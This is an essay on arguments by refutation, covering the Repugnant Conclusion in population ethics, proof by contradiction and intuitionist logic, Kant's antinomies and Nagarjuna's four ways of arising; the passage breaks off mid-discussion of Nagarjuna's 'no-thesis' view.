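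Lycan recounts an objection by Barry Stroud that shows why debunking matters. An apprentice detective gets a list of everyone who was supposedly in a country house on the night of a murder, rules out all of them except the butler, and announces that he knows the butler did it. His master points out that the list came from the duke's secretary and may be incomplete. The apprentice cannot reply, "I know it was the butler, so you must be wrong." Stroud thought Moore was in the same position. Whether or not that is fair to Moore, the master has attacked the grounds for the apprentice's confidence, so the apprentice cannot treat that confidence as undiminished when he weighs it against the attack.

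McPherson argues that the reversal is considerably weaker in ethics than against the doctrines Moore aimed it at. Moore included no ethical claims in his list of common-sense certainties. Yet philosophers reject ethical theories in this way all the time, and in population ethics they have worked out in unusual detail what rejecting a theory this way commits them to.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

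Suppose we can measure how well a person's life goes with a number. Zero means the life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, a positive number means it is worth living, and a negative number means it is worse than nothing. On the total view, one population is better than another if and only if its members' total welfare is greater.

In 1984 the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit drew from views like this what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, quote his formulation: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit pictured such lives as offering little beyond muzak and potatoes. As a reductio of the total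 view, the argument runs:

1. Assume the total view.
2. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of 1,000 billion.
3. A population of 1,001 billion people at welfare 1 has a total of 1,001 billion.
4. So the larger population is better.
5. But the larger population is not better.
6. So the total view is false.

Steps 2 and 3 are arithmetic if welfare has such a scale. Some of Zuber's co-authors do not grant that it does, because they doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context. If the phrase does have a clear meaning, the argument depends on step 5, which is a moral judgement. A defender of the total view can deny step 5 without contradiction and reverse the argument, reasoning that the larger population is better because the total view is true.

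A defender might instead point out that no government will ever choose between these populations. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) discuss the possibility that, given the facts, every theory of population recommends the same climate policy. That would make the total view safer to use but would not make it true, because the view also ranks populations nobody could create.

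### Why the average view does not win by default

Even if step 5 is right, it does not establish the average view, because the total and average views are contraries and may both be false. On the average view, the population with the higher average welfare is better, so ten billion people at 100 are better than any number at 1. That result may appeal to anyone who accepts step 5.

Suppose a million people live in torment, each with a welfare level of −100. Adding another million people at −50 raises the average to −75, so on the average view this is an improvement, even though the only change is that a million more people are suffering. Parfit called the result absurd in a similar case, in which tyrants truthfully tell their victims that any children they have will suffer slightly less than they do.

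Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, describes a related problem, the Sadistic Conclusion, which says that it can be better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than to add people whose lives are worth living. Suppose there is one person at welfare 100. Adding two people at 1 lowers the average to 34, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 49.5, so the average view favours adding the person at −1.

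A third proposal is to count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some critical level, say 10, and to add up how far each person is above or below it. Lives at welfare 1 then make the world worse, and the Repugnant Conclusion no longer follows. But a person at 5 counts as −5, and a person in torment at −100 counts as −110. A million people in torment then total −110 million, and 23 million people at 5 total −115 million. The proposal therefore ranks the 23 million as the worse population, even though all of them have lives worth living.

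### The impossibility theorems

Arrhenius proved that these failures are not due to a lack of ingenuity. His theorem of 2000 concerns theories that rank all possible populations by welfare alone. He asks such a theory to meet three conditions:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
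- There is some number of excellent lives that can make up for one life slightly worse than nothing. Adding all of these is at least as good as adding the same number of people with lives barely worth living.

He also requires the theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and an anti-egalitarian conclusion, which is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. No theory can meet all six requirements.

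The proof assumes that any two populations are comparable, so one way out is to say that some are not. Another is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, blocks both of these exits with a theorem that does not need every pair of populations to be comparable and does not require a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Its five conditions are, roughly:

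- An equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
- Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones is worth making one person slightly worse off.
- Taking a little from one well-off person does not make things worse if it brings enough badly off people up to nearly the same level.
- Some amount of misery is bad enough that adding it is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many.
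- Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

The total view fails the last condition. It ranks ten billion people at welfare −100 plus 2,001 billion at 1 above ten billion at 100, because the first population has a total of 1,001 billion and the second has 1,000 billion. Arrhenius calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. One can accept the original Repugnant Conclusion and reject this one by giving suffering extra weight, but then one must give up another of the five conditions.

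A theorem of this kind doesn't settle which condition to reject. Arrhenius presents his results as showing that his conditions cannot all be satisfied while avoiding various repugnant conclusions. Thomas, in a shorter reconstruction of the proofs, presents them as showing that the other conditions imply those conclusions. The two presentations are mathematically equivalent, but readers can easily take Arrhenius's as a problem for ethics and Thomas's as an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion.

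### The case for accepting the conclusion

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, takes it as an argument for the conclusion. He simplifies one of Parfit's own proofs to a comparison of three worlds:

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
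| Z | The same 100 million people, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ is better than A, because the original million all gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z is better than A+, because the same people have higher total welfare, higher average welfare and perfect equality. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. Repeating the argument with other numbers leads to the Repugnant Conclusion in general.

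The first step draws the most objections. Huemer defends it with the principle that one world is better than another if everyone who would live in either has a self-interested reason to prefer it. Some philosophers reply that we should not count benefits to people who would otherwise never exist. But even if we exclude those benefits, A+ is still better for the original million.

Huemer also tries to debunk the intuition that Z is worse than A. When we compare the two worlds, we may imagine living in each, and we would rather live in A. We are also bad at grasping large numbers. Huemer says that if a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick is folded in half fifty times, most people guess it ends up less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. We also find it hard to picture a life that is just worth living, and may picture one that is slightly bad instead.

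### The case for rejecting it

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit answers the point about large numbers. He believes that no number of barely good lives would be better than many excellent ones, and he says we can understand this belief without being able to imagine a trillion people. We can, but people also understand the question about the folded paper and still get it wrong. The better reply for Parfit is that we can discover our mistake about the paper by multiplying, but we have no comparable check on the value of a trillion lives, because adding up their welfare assumes the view under dispute.

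Parfit's own examples give some support to Huemer's point about picturing low-quality lives. Parfit finds the conclusion much less repugnant if the people in Z live for a single ecstatic hour than if they live long, drab lives. How repugnant it seems therefore depends on details of their lives that the welfare numbers don't include.

Parfit's alternative is that each barely good life adds value, and their total value can grow without limit, yet enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones. He calls this lexical superiority. It would be contradictory if values were positions on a line, since a total that grows without limit must eventually pass any fixed point, but Parfit denies that they are. He thinks no physicist could be precisely as great a genius as Bach, nor any composer precisely as great a genius as Einstein, and that many comparisons of value are imprecise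 in the same way.

Parfit uses this against another argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, which goes from A to Z by small steps. At each step a much larger population has slightly worse lives, and each change is supposed to be an improvement. He replies that in some parts of the sequence the new population is merely not worse than the last, and "not worse than" is not transitive. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, but the first writer's life is worse than the second's.

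This is a good reply to an argument with many small steps. It is weaker against Huemer's argument, which has only two steps, each of which he claims is an outright improvement. Someone who holds Parfit's view would probably have to deny that Z is better than A+, on the ground that losing every excellent life matters more than gaining equality and a higher average. Huemer objects that there is no sharp boundary between excellent things and good ones. In an earlier paper, Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser music could make up for losing Mozart, and Huemer asks how this can be so when Haydn is only slightly inferior. Parfit's later view replaces the sharp boundary with a zone of imprecision. That is more believable, but people who care a great deal about the badly off may still find the view too hard to accept.

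### Comparing the costs

The usual view is that a repugnant consequence counts against a theory, and that we should choose among theories by comparing the consequences we would have to accept with each. This is a reply to the objection that such refutations settle nothing, since a determined defender can always accept the consequence.

| View | What its defenders have to accept |
|---|---|
| Total | Enough barely good lives are better than ten billion excellent ones |
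| Average | Adding people in misery can be an improvement |
| Critical level | Enough people with lives worth living are worse than a million in torment |
| Diminishing value: each extra life at a given level adds less | Some versions have the Sadistic Conclusion, and others favour inequality |
| Person-affecting: nothing is worse unless it is worse for someone | Creating ten billion people in agony is no worse if those already alive gain slightly |
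| Lexical | Greater equality and higher average welfare can make things worse if the best lives are lost |

Accepting a consequence also affects what else a person can believe. Suppose somebody is 95 per cent sure of each of Huemer's premises: that A+ is better than A, that Z is better than A+, and that "better than" is transitive. The chance that at least one is false is at most 15 per cent, so this person cannot coherently be more than 15 per cent sure that Z is not better than A. Somebody who is 90 per cent sure that Z is not better than A must have doubts about the three premises that add up to at least 90 percentage points. By the same reasoning, nobody who grants the background assumptions of Arrhenius's later theorem can coherently be more than 80 per cent sure of each of its five conditions.

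A bad consequence that every theory shares is no reason to prefer one theory to another. Zuber and colleagues report an argument that even the average view has consequences much like the Repugnant Conclusion once other people already exist. Suppose a million people have a welfare level of −10. Adding 10,000 people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, while adding a million people at 1 raises it to −4.5. The average view therefore favours adding the million barely good lives over the 10,000 excellent ones.

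Zuber and 28 other philosophers, economists and demographers, writing in the journal *Utilitas*, agreed that a theory's implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that it is inadequate. They also agreed that the conflict among plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may decide whether it is adequate. As a group they did not endorse the conclusion, and their reasons differed. Some think it is true, while others think the intuition against it is unreliable or the question is badly defined. Their agreement is not itself an argument, but it does show that specialists no longer treat step 5 as secure enough to refute a theory by itself. Parfit had already moved in this direction in a 2017 paper, where he called his earlier reasoning a mistake because "we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by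 claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

Weighing a view's bad consequences still requires judging how much each intuition should count. Huemer proposes revising an intuition more readily if it conflicts with firmer ones, if we can explain how people might hold it by mistake, if several independent arguments count against it, if nothing else supports it, or if the contrary view has a natural explanation. He thinks the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion meets all of these conditions. In 2000, Arrhenius found the arguments for accepting that conclusion less than satisfactory.

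Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, stress that formal proofs rule out any theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without rejecting some highly plausible principle. Huemer infers that we should stop searching for such a theory and accept the conclusion. But someone who is more confident that Z is worse than A can accept the same proofs and give up the claim that Z is better than A+ instead.

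## Proof by contradiction in mathematics

Huemer and Parfit can agree that a proof is valid and still reject different premises. Mathematicians who reach an absurdity rarely have this disagreement. They have already proved their auxiliary premises, and the absurdity is a strict contradiction, which nobody can accept as merely surprising. The only alternatives are a claim and its negation, so there is no third possibility to overlook. The physicist Pierre Duhem thought physics lacked this last advantage.

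### The square root of 2

A number is rational if it equals a fraction of two whole numbers, and irrational otherwise. The fraction 7/5 is close to √2, since its square is 1.96, and 99/70 is closer, but no fraction equals √2 exactly. Aristotle used the geometrical form of this result as an example of a proof through the impossible.

The proof relies on two facts. Any fraction can be reduced to lowest terms, so that its numerator and denominator have no common factor except 1. And a whole number whose square is even must be even, because an odd number times an odd number is odd.

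1. Suppose that √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor except 1.
2. Squaring both sides gives 2 = a²/b², so a² = 2b².
3. So a² is even, and therefore a is even.
4. Since a is even, it is twice some whole number c. Putting 2c for a in step 2 gives 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c².
5. So b² is even, and therefore b is even.
6. Then a and b have the common factor 2, which contradicts step 1.
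7. So no fraction equals √2.

To keep believing in the fraction, someone would have to deny one of the two facts, and each has a short proof from simpler facts about whole numbers. The culprit problem remains in principle. Jacquette (2008), in *Mathematical Proof and Discovery Reductio ad Absurdum*, considers the proof that there is no greatest even number: if N were the greatest, N + 2 would be a greater one. He points out that we could logically keep N as the greatest and deny that N + 2 is even. But then we would mean something different by "even".

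His next example shows why the auxiliary premises need proofs. The supposition is that N is the greatest prime number, and the auxiliary premise is that multiplying together all the primes below N and adding 1 gives a prime greater than N. Jacquette asks whether we might blame this premise instead of the supposition, and answers that it has a proof of its own. In fact it is false. If N is 17, the calculation gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The theorem still holds, because a better proof doesn't need the premise. In that proof, we multiply all the primes up to and including N and add 1. The new number must have a prime factor, which cannot be any of the primes we multiplied, since dividing by any of them leaves a remainder of 1.

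Step 7 also assumes that no contradiction is true. Dialetheists such as Graham Priest believe a few are, so for them a contradiction refutes an assumption only if we can rule out that the contradiction is true.

### Two arguments that look alike

The proof about √2 starts from a claim and ends with its denial. Many other proofs start from a denial and end with a claim. Mathematicians tend to call both "proof by contradiction", but they are different principles, as the Slovenian mathematician Andrej Bauer argues in *Five Stages of Accepting Constructive Mathematics* (2017):

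| | Assume | Derive | Conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a negation | A | a contradiction | not-A |
| Proof by contradiction | not-A | a contradiction | A |

"Irrational" means "not rational", so the proof that √2 is irrational belongs in the first row. So does the detective's conclusion that Mara did not stay at her sister's. Bauer also includes Russell's proof that there is no set of all sets and Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than members.

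In the second row, the contradiction refutes not-A, so not-not-A follows directly. To reach A, we must cancel the two negations, a step logicians call double negation elimination. It is equivalent to the law of excluded middle, which holds that for every statement A, either A or not-A is true.

In *Proof of negation and proof by contradiction* (2010), a post on his blog Mathematics and Computation, Bauer argues that substituting not-A for A in the first row gives only not-not-A. Getting from there to the A in the second row requires cancelling the negations, which is the very principle in question. One reader objected that classical mathematicians treat the positive and negative forms of a statement as interchangeable. Bauer replied that even in classical logic the two forms are equivalent rather than identical, and that proving their equivalence uses excluded middle.

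The wording of a proof may not reveal which kind it is. Euclid's proof that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides doesn't need double negation elimination, although it looks like a case of the second row because he assumes that two sides are unequal and concludes that they are equal. He refutes the supposition that one side is longer than the other. If neither is longer, they are equal, and Bauer notes that this last step holds without excluded middle.

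### An example with two candidates

A standard illustration of what excluded middle can do is the theorem that an irrational number raised to an irrational power is sometimes rational. Let r be √2 raised to the power √2, which is about 1.63. By excluded middle, r is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, we have our example at once, because √2 is irrational. If r is irrational, we raise it to the power √2:

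r^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2

So one of these two rows gives numbers a and b of the kind we want:

| If r is | a | b | a^b |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational | √2 | √2 | r |
| irrational | r | √2 | 2 |

The theorem is now proved, but we cannot yet give an example. *Elusive Transcendentals* (ThatsMaths, 2023) remarks that the proof does not show which row is correct. In the 1930s, Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider proved a much deeper theorem, which implies that r is irrational, so the second row is correct.

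The computer scientist Robert Harper recast the argument as a refutation in a comment on another of Bauer's Mathematics and Computation posts, *Constructive gem* (2009). Suppose that an irrational number raised to an irrational power is always irrational. Then r = √2^√2 is irrational, and so is r^√2. But r^√2 is 2, a contradiction, so such powers are not always irrational. This proves a negation and does not need excluded middle, but it does not establish the positive conclusion that there is a pair of irrational numbers with a rational power. Classical mathematicians can draw that conclusion immediately because they take "there exists an x" to mean that it is false that every x fails, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* explains.

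A simple direct example shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let a be √2 and let b be log₂ 9, the power to which we must raise 2 to get 9. Then a^b is the square root of 2^b, which is the square root of 9, or 3. We still have to show that b is irrational. If b were a fraction m/n, with m and n positive integers, then 2^m would equal 9^n, which is impossible because 2^m is even and 9^n is odd. Like the proof that √2 is irrational, this proves a negation. The example therefore depends on two refutations, one for each number, but neither has to find the numbers.

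Bauer thinks the classical proof is a poor example of why excluded middle is useful, since r is in fact irrational and the case in the first row of the table never occurs. In *Intuitionists and excluded-middle* (2005), the logician Dana Scott similarly argued that proving r irrational is hard, while many explicit examples have fairly elementary proofs. They are right about this theorem, but it doesn't follow that an explicit example can always be found for others.

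### What the intuitionists object to

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer began to question excluded middle in 1908, and his student Arend Heyting later worked out a logic without it. They and their followers, the intuitionists, hold that a mathematical statement is true only if somebody has carried out a construction that establishes it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Mathematics*.

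For an intuitionist, asserting A means having a proof of A, and asserting not-A means having a method that would turn any proof of A into a proof of an absurdity. The argument that √2 is irrational is such a method, because it derives a contradiction from any fraction that supposedly equals √2. Someone who refutes not-A has shown that no such method can exist for A. This is useful because it means nobody will ever refute A, but it doesn't prove A. An intuitionist with only this result will therefore assert not-not-A, but not A.

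Brouwer thought that people had learned excluded middle from finite cases and then extended it to infinite ones without justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* illustrates this with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. We can check whether both numbers in a particular pair are prime by trying every possible divisor. We can't find out by searching whether there are infinitely many such pairs, because the search would never finish. Mathematicians had still not proved that there are in September 2026, according to a Polish news report, Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026). An intuitionist would therefore not yet assert "either there are infinitely many twin primes or there are not".

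A proof could make this example unusable at any time, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem, which Brouwer himself used as an example. His objection would still stand, because he thought the law of excluded middle holds only if every mathematical problem has a solution, and he saw no reason to believe that.

Intuitionists do not believe in a third option between true and false. Bauer points out that a statement that was neither would make both not-A and not-not-A hold, which is a contradiction by anyone's logic. They can even prove that excluded middle is irrefutable:

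1. Suppose that "A or not-A" is false.
2. If A were true, "A or not-A" would be true, so A cannot be true. That gives us not-A.
3. But if not-A holds, then "A or not-A" is true, which contradicts step 1.
4. So it is not the case that "A or not-A" is false.

Each step here proves a negation or draws an immediate consequence. Deriving excluded middle itself would also require cancelling the two negations in line 4, a step the intuitionist does not take.

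In 1929 Valery Glivenko proved that this pattern holds throughout propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A formula A has a classical proof if and only if not-not-A has an intuitionistic one, so whenever a classical mathematician proves A, an intuitionist can prove that A is irrefutable. The theorem fails once we add "all" and "some", but Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen each found a more elaborate way to translate classical proofs into intuitionistic ones that covers those as well. Therefore, if classical arithmetic contains a contradiction, intuitionistic arithmetic does too, and giving up excluded middle there does not reduce the risk of inconsistency.

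For two kinds of claim, a proof by contradiction guarantees that an intuitionistic proof exists. The first kind is negative claims. Refuting the denial of a negative claim establishes it, since three negations are equivalent to one, as Brouwer showed. The second kind is statements in arithmetic such as "for every number there is a larger prime", where a calculation can check whether a given number will do. Any such statement that has a classical proof also has an intuitionistic one.

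### The classical reply

A classical mathematician can accept all these results about what intuitionists can prove and still deny that truth depends on proof. On this view, r was already irrational before Gelfond and Schneider were born. If every mathematical statement is either true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which, then refuting not-A establishes A. Intuitionists do not accept that premise, but they have found no mistake in the reasoning that follows from it.

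In 1927 David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the time, compared taking excluded middle away from mathematicians to forbidding boxers to use their fists. He thought that only wretched remnants of mathematics would survive. Bauer thinks Hilbert's judgment was fair in 1927, when the intuitionists had produced little, but stopped being fair in 1967, when Errett Bishop published a book that rebuilt much of analysis without the law.

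Surprisingly, without excluded middle we cannot prove that every subset of a finite set is finite. For a constructive mathematician, a set is finite only if we can list its members. For any statement P, there is a subset of {0} that contains 0 if P is true and is empty if P is false. Listing the members of this subset would tell us whether P is true, so a proof that all such subsets are finite would let us decide every statement.

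One can care about the difference without sharing Brouwer's view of truth. Bauer describes a setting in which a statement counts as true only if a computer program can supply the evidence for it. For the statement that every real number either is or is not zero, the program would receive a number as a series of better and better approximations and have to answer "zero" or "not zero". If the approximations begin 0.000000, a later digit might still be nonzero, however long the program waits. Bauer shows that a program that always answered correctly could also be used to decide whether any other program will ever stop, which is impossible. Excluded middle therefore fails in this setting, but Bauer says this doesn't affect ordinary mathematics, because we are not machines.

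The intuitionists have shown that a classical proof by contradiction can establish that something exists without giving us any way to find it. I do not think they have shown that such proofs reach false conclusions.

### Knowing that and knowing why

People who fully accept proofs by contradiction as valid have often found them unsatisfying. Aristotle used them constantly. M-Phi's *Indirect proofs in the Prior Analytics* (2013) describes how he shows that premises A and B yield C by combining A with not-C and deducing not-B. Yet in the *Posterior Analytics* he ranks them below direct proofs, because a direct proof starts from what is prior to the conclusion and better known. Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complained in their Port-Royal *Logic* (1662) that such proofs force us to agree without enlightening us, since the mind wants to know why something is true as well as that it is true.

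Arthur Schopenhauer made the same complaint in the nineteenth century, and one of his examples was Euclid's proof about the triangle. He thought the proof convinces readers that the sides are equal but gives them no insight into why, which they could gain only by seeing the ground of the theorem directly.

Jacquette defends reductio as a way of discovering new truths. He argues that an intuition about a theorem is only an educated guess until we have a proof, much like a hypothesis in science. An assumption made in order to derive a contradiction may also turn out to be consistent. In 1733 Giovanni Girolamo Saccheri tried to prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines by assuming that it was false and looking for an absurdity, and he persuaded himself that he had found one. In the nineteenth century Nikolai Lobachevsky and others developed the same assumption into a new, consistent geometry.

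This is a good answer to the view that reductio only confirms what we already knew. But Schopenhauer's complaint was about explanation, and a method can be excellent for discovery without explaining why its results are true. The example is also an odd choice, because the new geometry came from a reductio that failed.

A better answer may be that the lack of explanation belongs to particular proofs. Jacquette observes that we can rewrite any valid argument as a reductio by assuming that its conclusion is false and deriving a contradiction with its premises. Rewriting an illuminating proof this way makes it clumsier but keeps the illuminating part. We can also turn the proof about √2 into a direct one. The square of a whole number contains each of that number's prime factors twice as often as the number itself does. So a² contains an even number of 2s, while 2b² contains an odd number, and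 the two can never be equal. This uses much the same arithmetic as the seven steps above, but makes it obvious why √2 is irrational while √4 is not.

Students often find these proofs unconvincing even when they can follow them. Antonini and Mariotti (2006), in *Reasoning in an absurd world*, link this difficulty to the fact that students set out to prove one statement but actually prove another, which is then supposed to imply the first. The researchers interviewed a final-year pharmacy student about the theorem that if ab = 0, then a = 0 or b = 0. She assumed that neither number was zero and divided both sides by b, which gave a = 0/b = 0. She then began to doubt whether 0/b is still 0 if two non-zero numbers can multiply to zero, and could no longer tell what was true from what she was only assuming.

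She may use anything already established, including that 0/b = 0 for every b except zero. Mathematicians have proved this, and supposing something else for the sake of argument does not cancel their proof. If the supposition conflicted with that result, the contradiction would complete her proof by contradiction. The detective could not have said the same to Mara, because nobody had proved that the neighbour's clock was right.

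The physics student who called the last step an act of faith was talking to the same researchers, and he minded that step more than having to start from something false. Brouwer would have agreed with him when the conclusion is a positive claim. In later interviews, reported in *Intuitive acceptance of proof by contradiction*, Antonini found that students produce their own arguments that begin by supposing the claim false, and that they seem to find these more evident than formal proofs by contradiction. The trouble therefore does not seem to be with indirect reasoning as such.

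## Refuting a view without accepting its opposite

The proof that √2 is irrational works because a number either equals some fraction or does not. In disputes outside mathematics, the two sides often don't cover every possibility. If two neighbours are arguing about how Mara got home, one may say that her husband drove her and the other that her husband made her take the train. Showing that Mara has no husband refutes both claims. The claims are contraries, and they fail together because they share a false presupposition, which both neighbours take for granted without stating it.

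The contradictory of the first neighbour's claim is "it is not the case that Mara's husband drove her home", which is true if she has no husband. But most people would take "Mara's husband didn't drive her home" to mean that she has a husband and he didn't drive her home. Refuting the neighbour's claim supports only the contradictory, which does not imply that she has a husband.

People can also reject two opposed claims, in the sense of not accepting either, without calling either one false. Nobody knows how many stars are in our galaxy at this moment, so someone can decline to believe that the number is even and also decline to believe that it is odd, although one of the two must be true. Asserting that the number is neither even nor odd, however, would be a contradiction.

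### Kant's two proofs about the beginning of the world

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), thought that philosophers had been arguing about the age of the world much as the neighbours argue about the husband. He set out two proofs, each of which works by refuting the other side. The first is directed against a world without a beginning:

1. Suppose that the world has no beginning in time.
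2. Then an infinite series of states of the world has passed, one after another, before the present moment.
3. But going through an infinite series one member at a time never completes it.
4. So no such series can have passed, and the world has a beginning.

The other is directed against a beginning:

1. Suppose that the world has a beginning in time.
2. Then there was an earlier time when the world did not exist, which was an empty time.
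3. No part of an empty time differs from any other, so no part contains anything that would make a world begin then.
4. So nothing can begin in an empty time, and the world has no beginning.

Kant gave a similar pair of proofs about whether the world has limits in space, and insisted that he was not using lawyers' tricks on either side. But both proofs about time are open to objection. If the past has no first moment, nothing had to start infinitely long ago, and the time from any past moment to the present is finite. And time may have begun with the world, so that no empty time came before it. Kant knew of a similar reply from the followers of Leibniz, and answered that it replaces the world we perceive with another of which we know nothing.

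In *The Antinomy of Pure Reason*, the chapter that contains both proofs, Kant traces the conflict to an assumption that the world exists as a completed whole. If it does, its past must be either finite or infinite. Kant holds that the world in space and time exists only in actual and possible experience, which never presents the whole of it. He compares this to tracing a family's ancestors. Every ancestor we find had parents, so we always have reason to look for an earlier generation, but we need not suppose that the entire line is already there to be counted.

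Kant points out that a body with no smell smells neither good nor bad, so both descriptions of it are false. But every body is either good-smelling or not good-smelling, since the second group includes bodies without a smell. Similarly, "the world is infinite" and "the world is finite" both give the world a definite size, so both can be false if it has none. Kant therefore denies that the world is infinite without accepting that it is finite.

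Another of Kant's examples comes from the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea, who, according to Kant, said that the universe is neither moving nor at rest. Kant thought this was reasonable because all places are inside the universe, so the universe is not itself in a place and can neither stay in one nor leave it.

Kant then used the conflict to argue for his idealism. If the world is a whole that exists in itself, it is either finite or infinite. The two proofs show that it is neither, so it is not such a whole. This is a reductio, so the culprit problem applies to it. Someone who finds an infinite past easier to believe in than Kant's idealism can reject the first proof and still hold that the world is a whole that exists in itself. The argument also needs both refutations to be sound, because two bad arguments for opposite conclusions would show nothing about the world.

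### Why Kant trusted indirect proof only in mathematics

Later in the same book, in *The Discipline of Pure Reason in Regard to Its Proofs*, Kant rules out proving metaphysical claims by refuting their opposites. He admits that the method is rigorous and easy, since a single false consequence is enough to refute a proposition, and that contradictions are more vivid than direct proofs. But he worries that in metaphysics we easily mistake the limits of our own thinking for facts about things.

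Refuting a view does not commit us to its opposite in two cases. In the first, the view may conflict only with what we can conceive. Kant, for example, thought we cannot conceive of a being whose existence is unconditionally necessary, but that this does not entitle us to call such a being impossible. In the second, both sides may be describing an impossible object, such as the completed world. Whatever either side says about it is then wrong, so refuting one does not support the other.

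Kant thought that mathematicians are safe from this mistake. *Kant on Indirect Proofs* (Loparić, 1991) explains that, for Kant, mathematicians can always construct their concepts in intuition, as when a geometer draws or imagines a triangle, so they do not rely on words alone. Brouwer later argued that mathematicians are not safe when they reason about infinite collections. Natural scientists can usually catch the mistake by comparing repeated observations, but metaphysicians can neither construct their concepts in intuition nor check them against observations.

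Kant describes metaphysics as a battlefield on which "the side permitted to open the attack is invariably victorious". Spectators who see only one attack will think the attacker has the better cause. We can avoid this mistake by letting the other side attack too and seeing whether it does just as well.

Kant's argument from the two proofs seems to break his rule. In his defence, he at first denies only that the world is a whole existing in itself, and he offers the argument as a supplement to a direct proof earlier in the book. But he then infers that the things we perceive in space and time are nothing outside our representations. That is a positive account of what they are, so by his own standards it has to rest on the direct proof.

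### Nagarjuna's four ways of arising

The Buddhist philosopher Nagarjuna, who lived in India some time between 150 and 250 CE, refuted four options instead of two. His school, the Madhyamaka or "middle way", denies that anything has an intrinsic nature, meaning a nature it has independently of everything else. It calls things that lack such a nature "empty".

Nagarjuna's main work begins with the question of how a thing could arise. Wisdom Experience's *Nāgārjuna's Middle Way*, a translation with commentary, gives his four options and the arguments that he and later commentators brought against them:

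| A thing arises from | Objection |
|---|---|
| itself | It would already exist, so there would be no point in its arising. If fire's heat were already in the fuel, we could warm our hands on unlit wood. |
| something else | Threads are as distinct from curds as they are from cloth, so we should expect to get curds from threads. |
| both | This has the faults of the first two options. |
| neither | Anything could appear at any time. |

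According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nāgārjuna, he concludes that all four options share the faulty premise that causes and effects have intrinsic natures, but he does not infer that causation is impossible.

Rejecting all four may look contradictory, because a thing that arises neither from itself nor from something else seems to fit the last row. The sixth-century commentator Bhaviveka answered that Nagarjuna negates each statement as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Madhyamaka* explains that "the arising of a thing is not from itself" suggests that it arises from something else, but "it is not the case that a thing arises from itself" does not.

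We can see why this helps by taking any thing and letting E be the claim that it has an intrinsic nature and arises. Let S be the claim that it arises from itself, and O the claim that it arises from something else. Nagarjuna then denies four statements:

1. E and S
2. E and O
3. E and both S and O
4. E and neither S nor O

If E were true, denying 1 and 2 would make S and O false, and 4 would then be true. But 4 is also denied, so E must be false, and all four denials are then consistent. E is like the claim that Mara has a husband.

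A modern reader is most likely to resist the objection to the second option. Weaving threads is regularly followed by cloth and never by curds, and if causation is just this kind of regularity, a cause can be distinct from its effect without everything causing everything. *Does causation entail emptiness?* (Westerhoff, 2023) discusses contemporary authors who use this argument to defend an earlier Buddhist theory against Nagarjuna.

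Nagarjuna also argues that an effect depends on its cause to exist, and that we call something a cause only because it has an effect, so neither is independent. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that causes and effects are completely independent. It is weaker against someone who thinks only that they are two distinct things.

The third option is also better than the table suggests. A block of marble is potentially a statue, and a sculptor makes that potential actual. The block and the statue share some matter but are not the same thing, so this option does not simply combine two views that Nagarjuna has already refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this description but adds that it does not support intrinsic natures, because the statue depends on the sculptor.

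### "I have no thesis"

Nagarjuna seems to have a thesis of his own, that all things are empty. In the *Vigrahavyavartani*, or "Dispeller of Disputes", he replies to an opponent who thinks this thesis undermines itself. If the thesis is itself empty, the opponent says, it cannot refute anything, just as a nonexistent fire cannot burn anything. If it is not empty, it is a counterexample to itself.

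Nagarjuna accepts that his statement is empty, but says that "empty" means dependent on other things, and not unreal. In verse 29 he adds that the fault would be his if he had a thesis, but that he has none. This is puzzling, since the rest of the book is full of theses. Westerhoff, in *The no-thesis view*, distinguishes three ways to understand it:

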